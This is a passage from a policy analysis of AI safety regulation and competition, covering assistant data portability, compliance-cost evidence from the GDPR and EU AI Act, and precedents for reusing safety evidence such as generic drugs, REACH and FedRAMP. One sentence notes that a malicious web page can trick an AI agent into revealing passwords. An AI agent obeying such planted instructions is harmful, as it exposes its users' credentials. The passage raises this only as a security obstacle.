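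Customers can get round part of this problem without a legal right. A user can ask an assistant to list what it remembers about them, then paste the list into a rival assistant. The list may be incomplete, because the assistant can leave things out and the company may hold information that the assistant isn't given. Firms outside the AI companies can also help. Fabric, for example, uses the DMA's tools to collect people's data from large platforms, organise it, and pass selected parts to AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using other software). Portability of this kind may give a new assistant information about a user who has never used a rival assistant.

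Prompts are easy to copy, but a prompt that works well on one model may give worse results on another. A company with a set of test questions and good answers can measure the difference quickly, so the tests may be more useful than the prompts when it switches models.

Fine-tuned models are the hardest to move. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a customer's own examples, such as an insurer's past claim letters. The resulting parameter changes work only with that model. Even if a supplier handed them over, a departing customer could not use them without the model itself, which a developer of closed models will not provide. The insurer can keep its letters and pay to train a rival's model on them. If it had fine-tuned an open-weight model, it could take the whole model to another host.

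An employee may have connected an AI agent to the company's email, calendar and accounts. A new supplier's agent would need permission for each of these, and the company's security staff would have to repeat their checks.

AI may make some of this work cheaper. An import tool that was too expensive for a small company in 2020 may now take an afternoon to build. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that agents can write the code that connects two systems, or use a website as a person would when its owner provides no other access. The best score on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, rose from about 9 percent in 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, compared with 78 percent for people.

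Agents face legal and security obstacles as well as technical ones. Marro and Torr note that many companies' terms forbid automated access, and that a malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat permission for agents as a separate question from data portability. In their economic model, users and agent companies invest less in an agent if a platform can shut it out at any time. They propose requiring platforms to admit agents certified as secure and accountable. This rule would give new agent companies more reliable access, but certification would add to their fixed compliance costs.

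### Portability and the compliance bill

Customer portability would probably help individuals with years of conversations more than companies that already work with several suppliers. It would also help smaller businesses that have no staff to manage a move. Experience with the DMA suggests that design matters, since many people abandon a transfer at the consent screens, and an export is of little use until a rival can read it. For AI services, a common format for conversations and memory would help customers more than a right to download a file.

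Even a well-designed portability rule would do little about the cost of safety regulation. A developer with $600 million in revenue and, as an illustration, $5 million a year in compliance costs under the state laws would spend 0.83 percent of its revenue on compliance. If portability brought in enough customers to raise revenue by 10 percent, that share would fall to 0.76 percent. If the developer could instead reuse half of the compliance work, the share would fall to 0.42 percent. Portability would have to double the developer's revenue to achieve the same reduction.

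For a developer below the $500 million threshold, winning customers can even raise compliance costs. A firm with $470 million in revenue that grew by 10 percent would reach $517 million and take on the heavier duties the next year. The extra $47 million in sales would far exceed an extra $5 million in costs, so the firm would still want the customers, but their data would not help it meet those duties.

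## Studies of how compliance costs change market concentration

Reusing safety records can help smaller AI developers only to the extent that compliance costs hurt them. California's AI safety law, the oldest of the three American ones, has been in force for less than a year, too short a time for a before-and-after study of its effect on competition. The best evidence comes from older rules in other industries, especially the GDPR. Besides granting a right to data portability, the GDPR requires firms to keep records of the data they process, secure it, report breaches and, in many cases, appoint a data protection officer. Like the AI laws, it combines paperwork with the threat of fines.

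### Website vendors after the GDPR

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos, count visitors and connect to social media. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, examined how the GDPR changed which of these vendors websites used. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

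A week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.5 vendors, down from 14.5. Sites tended to keep the large vendors and drop the small ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. The index rose by 17 percent for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25 percent for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436.

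Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Without them, the index fell from 46 to 43. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 99 percent of the time.

The overall concentration index had returned to its old level by the end of 2018, though advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust the first-week figures most, because vendor use had been growing before the law and they had no clean comparison group for the later months. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have brought vendors back as the threat of fines faded. A strictly enforced rule might have had a more lasting effect.

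R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* makes the 17 percent figure its leading example of regulation helping large firms, but omits the reversal.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites favoured large vendors because those vendors offered a better product or seemed legally safer. Unlike the usual complaint about fixed costs, this explanation implies that a small vendor could lose customers even if it complied fully and cheaply. An AI start-up might have the same problem if a hospital's lawyers felt more comfortable with a developer they already knew. A safety record that the lawyers could read and compare might help the start-up more than cheaper audits.

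The small group of vendors selling privacy compliance software gained directly from the law. Websites' use of this software more than doubled by the end of 2018, and the market for it became 56 percent more concentrated.

### Apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent. The number that became popular fell almost as much, so the missing apps included some that people would have wanted. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus by 32 percent.

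A 2022 critique from the University of Oxford argues that Google removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that it would delete apps that developers had not updated for recent versions of Android, its first large clear-out in ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, before the GDPR took effect in May. Apple's store, whose developers had to follow the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, continuing an earlier decline.

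Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes but concluded that they came either well before the GDPR or long after it. The comparison with Apple is hard to reconcile with their figure for exits. Their survey of 650 German app developers is better evidence that the law caused some exits, because developers gave their reasons. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had built. The survey can't confirm that a third of all apps left, since a developer who withdrew one app out of ten counts the same as one who withdrew their only app.

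The study also does not measure concentration. A store with fewer apps may have fewer small developers, or the same developers may each offer fewer apps.

### Profits and the cost of data

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared firms outside the EU in industries that sold a large share of their output to European consumers with firms in industries that sold little there. The data covered 276,638 companies with patents. Among technology firms, those most exposed to the GDPR had profits 2.1 percent lower after it took effect, but their sales did not change. One-off expenses and wage bills rose, while ordinary operating costs did not. This pattern fits a compliance cost better than a loss of customers. The effect on profits was no longer statistically significant in 2019.

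When Frey and Presidente measured firm size by number of employees, small firms did about 2 percentage points worse than large ones, but when they measured it by sales, there was no difference. They advise caution because their database contains too few small firms.

Earlier versions of this research produced much larger estimates. The working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) reported an 8 percent fall in profits across all exposed firms. Tech Monitor reported falls of 12 percent for small IT firms and 4.6 percent for large ones, and R Street repeats both figures. The journal version is a better guide because it counts only sales to consumers and excludes European firms, whose profits might have changed for other reasons.

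In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021 to compare EU firms with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data than the American firms and used 15 percent less computing. The researchers estimated that data would have to become 22 percent more expensive, on average, for firms to cut back this far.

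That increase hardly affected total costs, because data is a small part of what a firm pays for. The cost of storing and processing information rose by 3.9 percent, and total production costs rose by about 0.1 percent in manufacturing, 0.2 percent in services and 0.6 percent in software. R Street says MIT researchers found that the GDPR works like a 25 percent tax on smaller companies. If R Street means the study by Demirer, who works at MIT, the tax is on data, not on the whole business.

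The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which supports the critics. But the production estimates cover only costs that vary with output. They leave out the fixed costs that matter most for entry, such as a data protection officer's salary.

Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The large firms paid about 40 times as much, but they may have been 1,000 times as big. For example, compliance would cost 3.4 percent of sales for a smaller firm with sales of $50 million and 0.14 percent for a large firm with sales of $50 billion.

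Johnson (2024) surveyed the research and concluded that the GDPR raised costs, sped up exit and slowed entry. The studies agree fairly well on the direction of these effects. There is less evidence that the GDPR permanently increased concentration, and only the study of website vendors measured concentration directly.

### Small American banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened regulation of American banks after the financial crisis. By 2018 its rules had imposed more than $38.9 billion in costs and 82.9 million hours of paperwork, according to American Action Forum research cited by the R Street Institute. Between 2012 and 2019 the number of community banks (those with less than $10 billion in assets) fell by 30 percent, from 6,802 to 4,750. R Street attributes the decline to the rules.

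The number of federally insured banks and savings institutions in the United States fell from about 18,000 in the mid-1980s to fewer than 8,000 in 2010. Many failed, and many others merged after states and Congress lifted restrictions on where banks could open branches. The average decline was a little over 3 percent a year. At that rate, about a fifth of community banks would have disappeared between 2012 and 2019 without any new law.

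The actual decline was faster, so regulation may have had an effect. Other causes could also explain the difference, such as the slow recovery from the crisis and years of very low interest rates, which reduce what a small bank earns from lending. Dodd-Frank applied to the whole country at once, so there is no group of American banks outside it to use as a comparison.

The act's stress tests applied only to banks with more than $10 billion in assets, although R Street also writes that the act imposed similar tests on banks of very different sizes. Community banks were therefore exempt, but their number continued to decline despite this exemption. Either the act's other duties were costly enough to close small banks, or regulation was not the main reason they disappeared.

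### Where €400,000 and 17 percent came from

Two figures recur in debates about the cost of the EU AI Act: €400,000 for a single product and 17 percent of what a company spends on AI. Both derive from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out with two consultancies in 2020 for the European Commission.

The study estimated costs for "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students or decides who gets a place at a school. A company that makes such a system needs a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of building one from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. A 2021 paper by Ben Mueller, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, put the cost for a small business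 at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS believes Mueller added the top of the range to the first year's upkeep.

The 17 percent is the extra cost for a company that does none of what the act requires before it takes effect. Mueller's paper applied that figure to all AI spending and reached a total of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, which would reduce the total to about €3 billion. The total would be lower still after subtracting the cost of things companies already do, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

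Mueller defended the higher figure for small firms. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that counting the quality management system would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if this were true, the law would hardly be necessary. Both sides had a point, because an established maker of medical devices will extend its existing procedures to AI, while a start-up with its first product has to pay for the whole system.

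Later sources reported the figures less precisely. Voss (2022), then a member of the European Parliament, wrote that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000", which turned an upper limit into a lower one. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gave €320,000 to €600,000 for a firm with 50 workers. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, applied the €400,000 to "AI systems and models", and Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, repeated both numbers.

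Neither number measures a frontier developer's compliance costs. The draft that CEPS studied had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and the quality management duty applies to makers of high-risk systems.

The original estimates may still be too low for the products they cover. Voss objected that they assumed an hourly wage of €32, well below what AI specialists and compliance lawyers earn. In a 2026 text, the Council of the EU acknowledged that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

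### The cost for developers of general-purpose models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what developers of general-purpose models would spend to comply with the most demanding version of the rules then under negotiation, a European Parliament draft that required internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society is a non-profit organisation that wanted stricter rules for these developers than the negotiators were discussing.

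The calculation assumes that a developer hires five extra people for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations, and that evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing. It adds a fee for outside evaluators, which also rises with the size of the model, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. In the table, compliance cost is the sum of these parts, and investment includes chips, other hardware, a year of salaries and energy.

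| Training operations | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

From the smallest model to the largest, investment rises 33-fold and the compliance cost rises 1.7-fold. Both sides can cite this estimate, because compliance is cheap compared with building a frontier model but is also close to a fixed cost. Relative to investment, compliance costs the smallest developer in the table 19 times as much as it costs the largest.

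The investment figures are overstated because they count the full price of the hardware against one model, although a developer can reuse the chips. If only a tenth of the hardware cost were assigned to each model, the share at 10^26 operations would be about 0.6 percent, which is still small.

A bigger problem is that The Future Society counts only the costs that the law adds to a company's existing safety work. It assumes that the five evaluators join a testing team the developer already has, as OpenAI and Google did, but a newcomer may have no such team. If it had to hire 20 specialists at about €425,000 a year each, the highest salary in the estimate, that would cost another €8.5 million, equal to 0.4 percent of the investment in a model at 10^26 operations, 3.6 percent at 10^25 and 14 percent at 10^24. The burden on newcomers therefore depends heavily on a law's computing threshold,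 and would be minor at the American one (10^26) but noticeable at the EU's (10^25).

The estimate also predates the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models, so it excludes the cost of meeting the code's commitments. It covers neither the quarterly risk summaries in the American state laws nor the yearly audit in Illinois. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the duties and penalties in the three states but gives no compliance costs.

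### The burden by revenue

Based on The Future Society's figures, a developer that released four models a year at 10^26 operations, and paid for its documentation and quality system once, would spend about €4.6 million. A plausible rough figure for the cost of the state laws is therefore $5 million a year for a company that already tests its models, though a newcomer could pay several times as much. The table shows how the burden changes with a company's size.

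| Annual revenue | Cost of $1 million | Cost of $5 million | Cost of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

A $5 million cost is 1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold, and even that is small compared with the burden of some other rules. According to R Street, the US Food and Drug Administration found that farms with sales between $25,000 and $250,000 spend 6 percent of their sales complying with food safety rules.

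Compliance costs look even smaller next to training costs. A company with $500 million in revenue that invests €2 billion in a model would lose far more from a failed training run than from compliance. Under the entry formula in Salop's model, a compliance cost reduces the number of firms by a tenth only if it reaches about 23 percent of other fixed costs. Even if a developer attributed only a tenth of its hardware costs to each model, compliance for a model trained with 10^26 operations would have to cost about €56 million to have that effect.

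A newcomer may lose more from delay than it spends on compliance. The Future Society assumes more than five months of internal evaluation for a model trained with 10^26 operations. If a developer expected a new model to bring in $100 million a year, each month of delay would cost it about $8 million in sales. Testing delays the leaders too, but they can run much of it during training with tools and staff they already have. Ready-made tests could save a newcomer time as well as money.

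Fines that do not grow with revenue are also a smaller burden for large companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the company at the threshold and 0.002 percent for the one with $50 billion. The GDPR sets its maximum fine at €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so the maximum is not a small expense even for the largest companies.

### Who writes the standards

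The cost of complying with a vague legal duty depends on the detailed standards that follow it. A law may require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, and a standard then specifies which tests to run, how often, and who runs them. The leading developers have the most experience with such tests, so they are likely to heavily influence the standards. OpenAI and Anthropic's September 2026 proposals for US-led technical standards made this influence a practical concern.

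A standard can favour the companies that write it even if they do not plan to exclude rivals. Suppose the leading companies each have a permanent team that attacks their models to find weaknesses, and a standard describes this as good practice. An auditor then looks for such a team. A newcomer that gets equally good results by hiring an outside firm for a month has to justify the difference or pay for a team, while the leaders' costs do not change.

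Standards also affect who has to comply. KPMG notes that the California and New York agencies that update the laws' definitions will consider national and international standards as well as changes in technology. A standards body dominated by large companies could therefore influence both what the duties are and how many firms have them. KPMG expects the number of covered firms to grow, possibly fast, by 2030.

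R Street recommends replacing detailed requirements with clear liability for harm, so that firms could choose the cheapest way to be safe. Experience with the GDPR suggests that this kind of flexibility can hurt small firms. Much of that law requires only "appropriate" measures, which left each firm to work out what would be enough. In the weeks after it took effect, many websites responded to the uncertainty by dropping small vendors. Large firms can afford lawyers to interpret a vague duty, but a small firm may prefer a checklist.

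Having no standard can also be expensive, as the delays to the EU AI Act show. Standards harm newcomers when they copy how the leading developers are organised, and a standard that specifies results would avoid much of that harm. For example, it could require evidence that a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, and accept that evidence from any well-documented test. A newcomer could then use an existing test instead of building a department, if the test works on its model and the regulator trusts the result.

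## Case records of industries that let newcomers reuse safety evidence

A ready-made test saves a new AI developer money only if the regulator lets the developer rely on it. Several other industries have laws that allow this. Because these laws let companies reuse evidence rather than help customers switch providers, they are closer precedents for portable safety records than the portability rules for phone numbers or bank data.

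| Scheme | Who relies on whose evidence | What the newcomer must still show | What the first firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US generic medicines | A generic maker relies on the original maker's clinical trials | Its product delivers the same ingredient in the same way | Years of sales without generic competition |
| US biological medicines | The maker of a close copy relies partly on the original trials | Its product is highly similar and works as well | 12 years without copies |
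| EU chemicals | Firms that register the same substance rely on one set of tests | It is the same substance | A share of the cost |
| US pesticides | A later applicant cites an earlier company's studies | Its product is identical or substantially similar | Ten years of exclusive use, then payment |
| US government cloud services (FedRAMP) | Federal agencies rely on one security review of a service | Each agency's own use of the service is secure | Easier sales to other agencies |

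### Generic medicines

A company that develops a medicine has to show in clinical trials, often with thousands of patients, that the medicine is safe and works. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a modern medicine in the United States generally had to show this again. The Hatch-Waxman Act ended that requirement. According to *The Hatch-Waxman Act* (Schacht and Thomas, 2012), Congress was trying to balance cheaper copies against the need for new drugs.

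The maker of a copy has to show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and that the two are bioequivalent, meaning that they deliver the same amount of the ingredient to the blood at the same speed. In a typical study, two or three dozen healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, and researchers measure the concentration in their blood. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the copy to the original, which is the range of statistical uncertainty around that ratio, to lie entirely between 80 and 125 percent. A copy that averages 97 percent of the original passes if its interval runs from 92 to 102 percent but fails if it runs from 78 to 120 percent.

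This cheap test can replace an expensive one because a medicine's effects depend mainly on which molecule reaches the blood and how much of it. The generic maker never sees the original trial data, because the FDA relies on its own earlier finding that the medicine is safe and effective. Confidentiality, one of the obstacles to reusing AI safety evidence, therefore need not prevent reuse if the regulator has seen the evidence and can tell when it applies.

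Generics accounted for 19 percent of American prescriptions in 1984, according to *Generic Utilization Rates, Real Pharmaceutical Prices, and Research and Development Expenditures*. Their share rose to 36 percent in 1994 and nearly 90 percent by 2017, according to Romero (2017), in *What About Generics?* The reference site PolicyRisk says generics are priced 80 to 85 percent below the original drugs and make up about 18 percent of drug spending. Together, the 90 percent share of prescriptions and the 18 percent share of spending imply that the average brand-name prescription costs about 41 times as much as the average generic one. This ratio doesn't measure competition, because many brand-name drugs are new and have no generic version.

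Generics also grew with help from states, which let pharmacists substitute them when a doctor prescribed the brand, and from insurers, which charged patients less for them. Substitution depends on the equivalence test. Because the FDA has rated the products equivalent, a pharmacist can swap them, and the generic maker does not have to persuade each doctor that its product is safe. Small website vendors had no such rating when sites dropped them in favour of Google after the GDPR.

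Prices can fall far enough to drive some newcomers out again. AAM (2024), the generic makers' trade association, says generics and other low-cost copies saved $408 billion in 2022. It also reports that the value of generic sales has fallen by $6.4 billion since 2017, and warns that very low prices push firms out of the market and lead to shortages. The association has an interest in higher prices, but its warning fits Salop's model, in which firms that cannot cover their fixed costs leave.

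Hatch-Waxman helps only companies that copy an existing product, which is a more important limit for the comparison with AI. A company with a new molecule for the same disease still has to run its own trials, so the act made old medicines cheap without making it easier to compete in developing new ones. A start-up that trains its own AI model looks more like the company with the new molecule, unless it can show by some measurement that its model behaves like one that has already passed the tests. A firm that hosts another developer's open-weight model unchanged is closer to a generic drug maker, and it can show that the model is the same by comparing the files.

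### When sameness is harder to prove

Biological medicines, such as antibodies, are large molecules that living cells produce. Two manufacturers using different cells will make slightly different molecules, and a blood test can't show that the differences are harmless. A 2010 law therefore created a separate category, the biosimilar, which must be highly similar to the original with no clinically meaningful difference. Its maker must provide detailed laboratory comparisons and studies in people, and has often had to run a clinical trial comparing it with the original.

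The Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that a copy of a biological medicine would take eight to ten years and $100 million to $200 million to develop, compared with three to five years and $1 million to $5 million for an ordinary generic. Both kinds of copy rely on the original developer's trials, so most of the gap comes from the difficulty of making the product and proving that it is the same as the original.

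Entry has been slower too, partly because similarity is hard to prove. The FDA approved the first biosimilar in 2015, five years after the law passed. The original maker also has 12 years of protection from copies, and patents can add to the delay. The FDA approved Amgen's version of the arthritis drug Humira in 2016, but Amgen did not sell it in the United States until 2023 because of a patent settlement.

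How much evidence a newcomer needs also depends on how well scientists can measure the product. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping the comparative clinical trial for many biosimilars, since laboratory analysis can now detect differences that a trial might miss. Better measurement can make reuse cheaper without a change in the law.

### Exclusivity as payment for testing

If a rival could rely on a company's trials as soon as they were finished, the company would pay the whole cost but share the benefit. Suppose trials cost $200 million, and the company earns $25 million more in a year without copies than in a year with them. Ignoring interest, it needs eight years of protection to recover the cost. With five years, it would recover only $125 million, so it would do better not to run the trials.

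The Hatch-Waxman Act lets generic drug makers rely on the original company's trials without paying for them. To compensate the original company for testing, the act bars the FDA from accepting applications that rely on a new medicine's trials until several years after the medicine is approved, and it restores part of the patent time that testing used up. Romero reports that brand-name drugs typically have about 13 years before generic competition.

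Newcomers can earn exclusivity as well. The first generic maker to challenge a brand's patent can get 180 days during which the FDA approves no other generic. This rewards the firm that pays for the lawsuit, since every later entrant benefits if a court invalidates the patent.

Nobody knows the right length of protection. *Generic Utilization Rates* argues that the balance has probably shifted too far from rewarding research as generics have taken most of the market. But each extra year of protection means patients pay the higher price for another year.

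These long periods suit products that sell for decades. Leading AI developers replace their models within months, so results about one model would be out of date long before a ten-year period ended. The underlying tests and software last longer, so a short period of exclusivity might make sense for them. A duty to share results for free could lead developers to test less, and the state AI laws would not prevent this, because each large frontier developer decides in its own framework how much testing to do.

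### Paying to cite a competitor's pesticide studies

American pesticide law combines exclusive rights to data with payment for its use. For ten years after a company registers a new active ingredient, nobody else may use its data without permission, according to the text published by GovInfo. The company can earn up to three more years by registering minor uses, typically on crops too small to repay the cost of testing.

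After that, a competitor may cite the data without permission if it offers to pay. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the right to payment lasts 15 years from the date the company submitted the data. Suppose a company submits its studies in 2020 and the agency registers the pesticide in 2022. Competitors would need permission until 2032, could cite the studies until 2035 if they offered to pay, and could cite them for free afterwards.

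The act does not say how to calculate the payment. A federal court in New York explained in *Union Carbide Agr. Products Co. v. Ruckleshaus* (1983) that the two companies negotiate, and if they cannot agree, either may take the matter to binding arbitration. The payment could vary widely. If studies cost $10 million and one newcomer wants to use them, it would pay $5 million under an equal split, but $500,000 under a split by sales if it had 5 percent of the market.

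A newcomer may not know how much it will owe when it applies. Taft's *Think Before You Cite*, a law firm's guide, warns that ignoring this liability can be an expensive mistake. The newcomer also cannot easily avoid paying afterwards, because a federal court ruled in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002) that courts can enforce an arbitration award. The uncertainty is hardest on small companies, which may not survive a large award. Legal texts and rulings show how the scheme works, but not how many newcomers it let in or whether it lowered the prices farmers pay.

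*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) would matter for any law that made AI developers share evidence they already hold. The Supreme Court held that a company's pesticide data could be property under the Constitution. If the government had promised to keep the data confidential and then let competitors rely on it, it might owe the company compensation. Companies that submitted data after 1978, when the law already provided for sharing, had no such claim. A sharing duty is therefore less likely to require compensation if legislators announce it before developers submit the evidence.

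### Splitting the cost of chemical tests

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires any firm that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with safety data. Larger tonnages require more data. Firms that register the same substance must do so jointly. The lead company submits the main file, and the others usually buy a letter of access, which gives them the right to refer to the data but not necessarily a copy of it.

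Sharing is meant to prevent repeated animal tests and save money. A firm first compares the composition of its product with that of the registered substance, which is often simple for a pure chemical and harder for a mixture such as a plant oil. It then pays a share of the costs. According to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour's *Registration fees*, this payment is usually thousands of euros and varies by substance.

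The law requires the cost split to be "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory". Since January 2016 a separate regulation has spelled out what this means. Firms pay only for the data that their own registration requires, and they can ask for an itemised bill. If negotiations fail, the newcomer can take the dispute to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which can let the newcomer refer to the tests if it has made every effort to agree and has paid its proportionate share. Study summaries become free for other registrants 12 years after a firm submits them.

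Small firms nevertheless complained about the cost. In a survey published by ECHA, some feared that larger companies could use cost sharing to force them out of the market. The trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases reported a recommendation to investigate letters of access priced far above what small firms considered affordable.

Splitting the cost equally explains part of the complaint, because a fixed compliance cost burdens the firms with the smallest sales most. Lower data requirements for small tonnages reduce this burden but don't eliminate it.

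A right to reuse evidence is worth little to a newcomer if its competitors can set the price. In the example based on Salop's model, a newcomer could afford to pay about 8 of a compliance cost of 20. If it split the cost equally with ten incumbents, it would owe about 1.8 and would enter, but if they charged it half the cost, or 10, it would stay out.

The Rose Sheet's *Never Mind IUCLID* reports that a study for ECHA found small firms were considering dropping products or cutting output to avoid registration. They were preparing for the last deadline for existing chemicals, May 31, 2018, which ECHA's *Final Segmentation Report* says covered substances of 1 to 100 tonnes a year. The study recorded intentions and opinions before the deadline, so it does not show how many firms left. Nearly 90,000 registrations had arrived by the deadline, so many firms were able to register, but that total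 does not show what happened to the rest.

Small firms found registration under REACH a heavy burden, even though proving that two chemicals are the same is usually much easier than proving it for two antibodies. The medicines cases therefore show only part of the problem. A newcomer must prove sameness to reuse safety evidence at all, and it must also be able to afford the price of that evidence.

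### One security review for many agencies

The General Services Administration runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews the security of cloud services, the software and computing that federal agencies use over the internet. An independent firm assesses a service, and multiple agencies can use the same file when deciding whether to buy it. FedRAMP does not judge whether an AI model behaves safely.

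FedRAMP is an example of reuse across regulators, so the reused record always describes the same company's product. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 300 approved services in April 2023. The 24 largest agencies had used those approvals 1,478 times, or about five times per service, up from 926 in July 2019.

Eight providers gave GAO cost estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because one provider's $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business's $3 million included staff, contractors and changes to its systems. A provider that had to repeat a $1.5 million assessment for five agencies would pay $7.5 million, so reuse could save it up to four fifths, though a provider with one agency customer would save nothing.

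The savings therefore go mainly to firms that already sell to many agencies. FedRAMP's public marketplace recorded 11,738 uses of approved services, according to the assessment firm Coalfire. Knox Systems, which sells help with approvals, reported 1,079 for a single Amazon service, about 9 percent of the total if the two counts date from about the same time. A $1.5 million assessment would cost Amazon about $1,400 per recorded use of that service. The marketplace listed one approval and no reuse for FleetCommander, a vehicle management product.

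But Amazon's marketplace figure of 1,079 uses includes approvals of other companies' products that run on its service. Those companies do not have to prove again that Amazon's data centres are secure. This downstream reuse makes entry cheaper for a small software company but ties it to a large supplier. Small businesses were over 30 percent of FedRAMP providers in January 2018, according to FedRAMP (2018), so the programme was not closed to them.

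### The cost of going first

Under the older process, most newcomers needed an agency to sponsor them. Sponsoring a service usually cost an agency between $69,000 and $400,000, according to GAO, and other agencies could then reuse the result. Each agency therefore had a reason to wait for another to go first. A trade group quoted in FedRAMP (2025) said that several agencies never sponsored a service and relied entirely on others' work. Providers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find.

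Exclusivity rewards drug companies for producing evidence that competitors later reuse, but FedRAMP gave the sponsoring agency nothing in return for a review that other agencies could reuse. States that accepted one another's reviews of AI developers could have the same problem. The fees that New York and Illinois charge large developers would help pay for reviewers in those two states.

A legal duty did not guarantee that agencies used the programme either. The government's budget office required agencies to buy only approved cloud services, but GAO found in 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies did not always do so. Nine still reported using unapproved services in the first quarter of fiscal 2023. ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP* had recommended requiring agencies to reuse existing approvals.

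Reuse also spreads any mistake in the original review. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that FedRAMP approved a Microsoft product for sensitive data although reviewers had complained for years that the company could not fully explain how it protected the information. Companies seeking FedRAMP approval hire and pay their own assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. AI audits in Illinois work the same way, though the state forbids fees that depend on the result. If other states or customers relied on those audits, one lenient auditor would do more damage.

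### When the product changes after the review

A medicine's formula can stay the same for decades, but a cloud service changes often. A review covers the version the assessor saw. Under FedRAMP's older rules, a provider needed approval before making a significant change. The Business Software Alliance complained in 2023 that approval took 4 to 12 months, compared with 12 to 18 months for a new product.

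Many companies responded by building a separate version for the government. According to FedRAMP (2025), nearly every service approved in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was one of these government versions, and they tended to be worse and more expensive than the commercial versions. The reusable record therefore covered a product that most customers did not use. FedRAMP has since begun to let providers notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking for approval first. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks would face the same choice between seeking approval for each update and letting the record go out of date.

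### The 2026 redesign

FedRAMP approved just over 350 services in its first 13 years, and even a newcomer with a sponsor could expect to wait two to three years. In March 2025 it announced a redesign called 20x, in which providers supply evidence on measurable security indicators, much of it automated, instead of long written descriptions. Companies no longer need a sponsor, and some in the pilot won approval in under two months, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026).

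FedRAMP's new entry level, Class A, accepts a SOC 2 Type II audit, which many software companies already have for commercial customers. FedRAMP (2026) gives a provider 12 months from its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher level. A newcomer can therefore use evidence it has already paid for and postpone the larger expense until it has federal sales.

FedRAMP has approved more services, with 144 in fiscal 2025 and a total that passed 500 in 2026, according to MeriTalk. Much of the increase in 2025 came from clearing a queue of nearly 90 older applications. FedRAMP also changed the purpose of its final review from removing all risk to checking that agencies have enough information to judge it. Less scrutiny, as well as better reuse, may therefore have contributed to faster entry.

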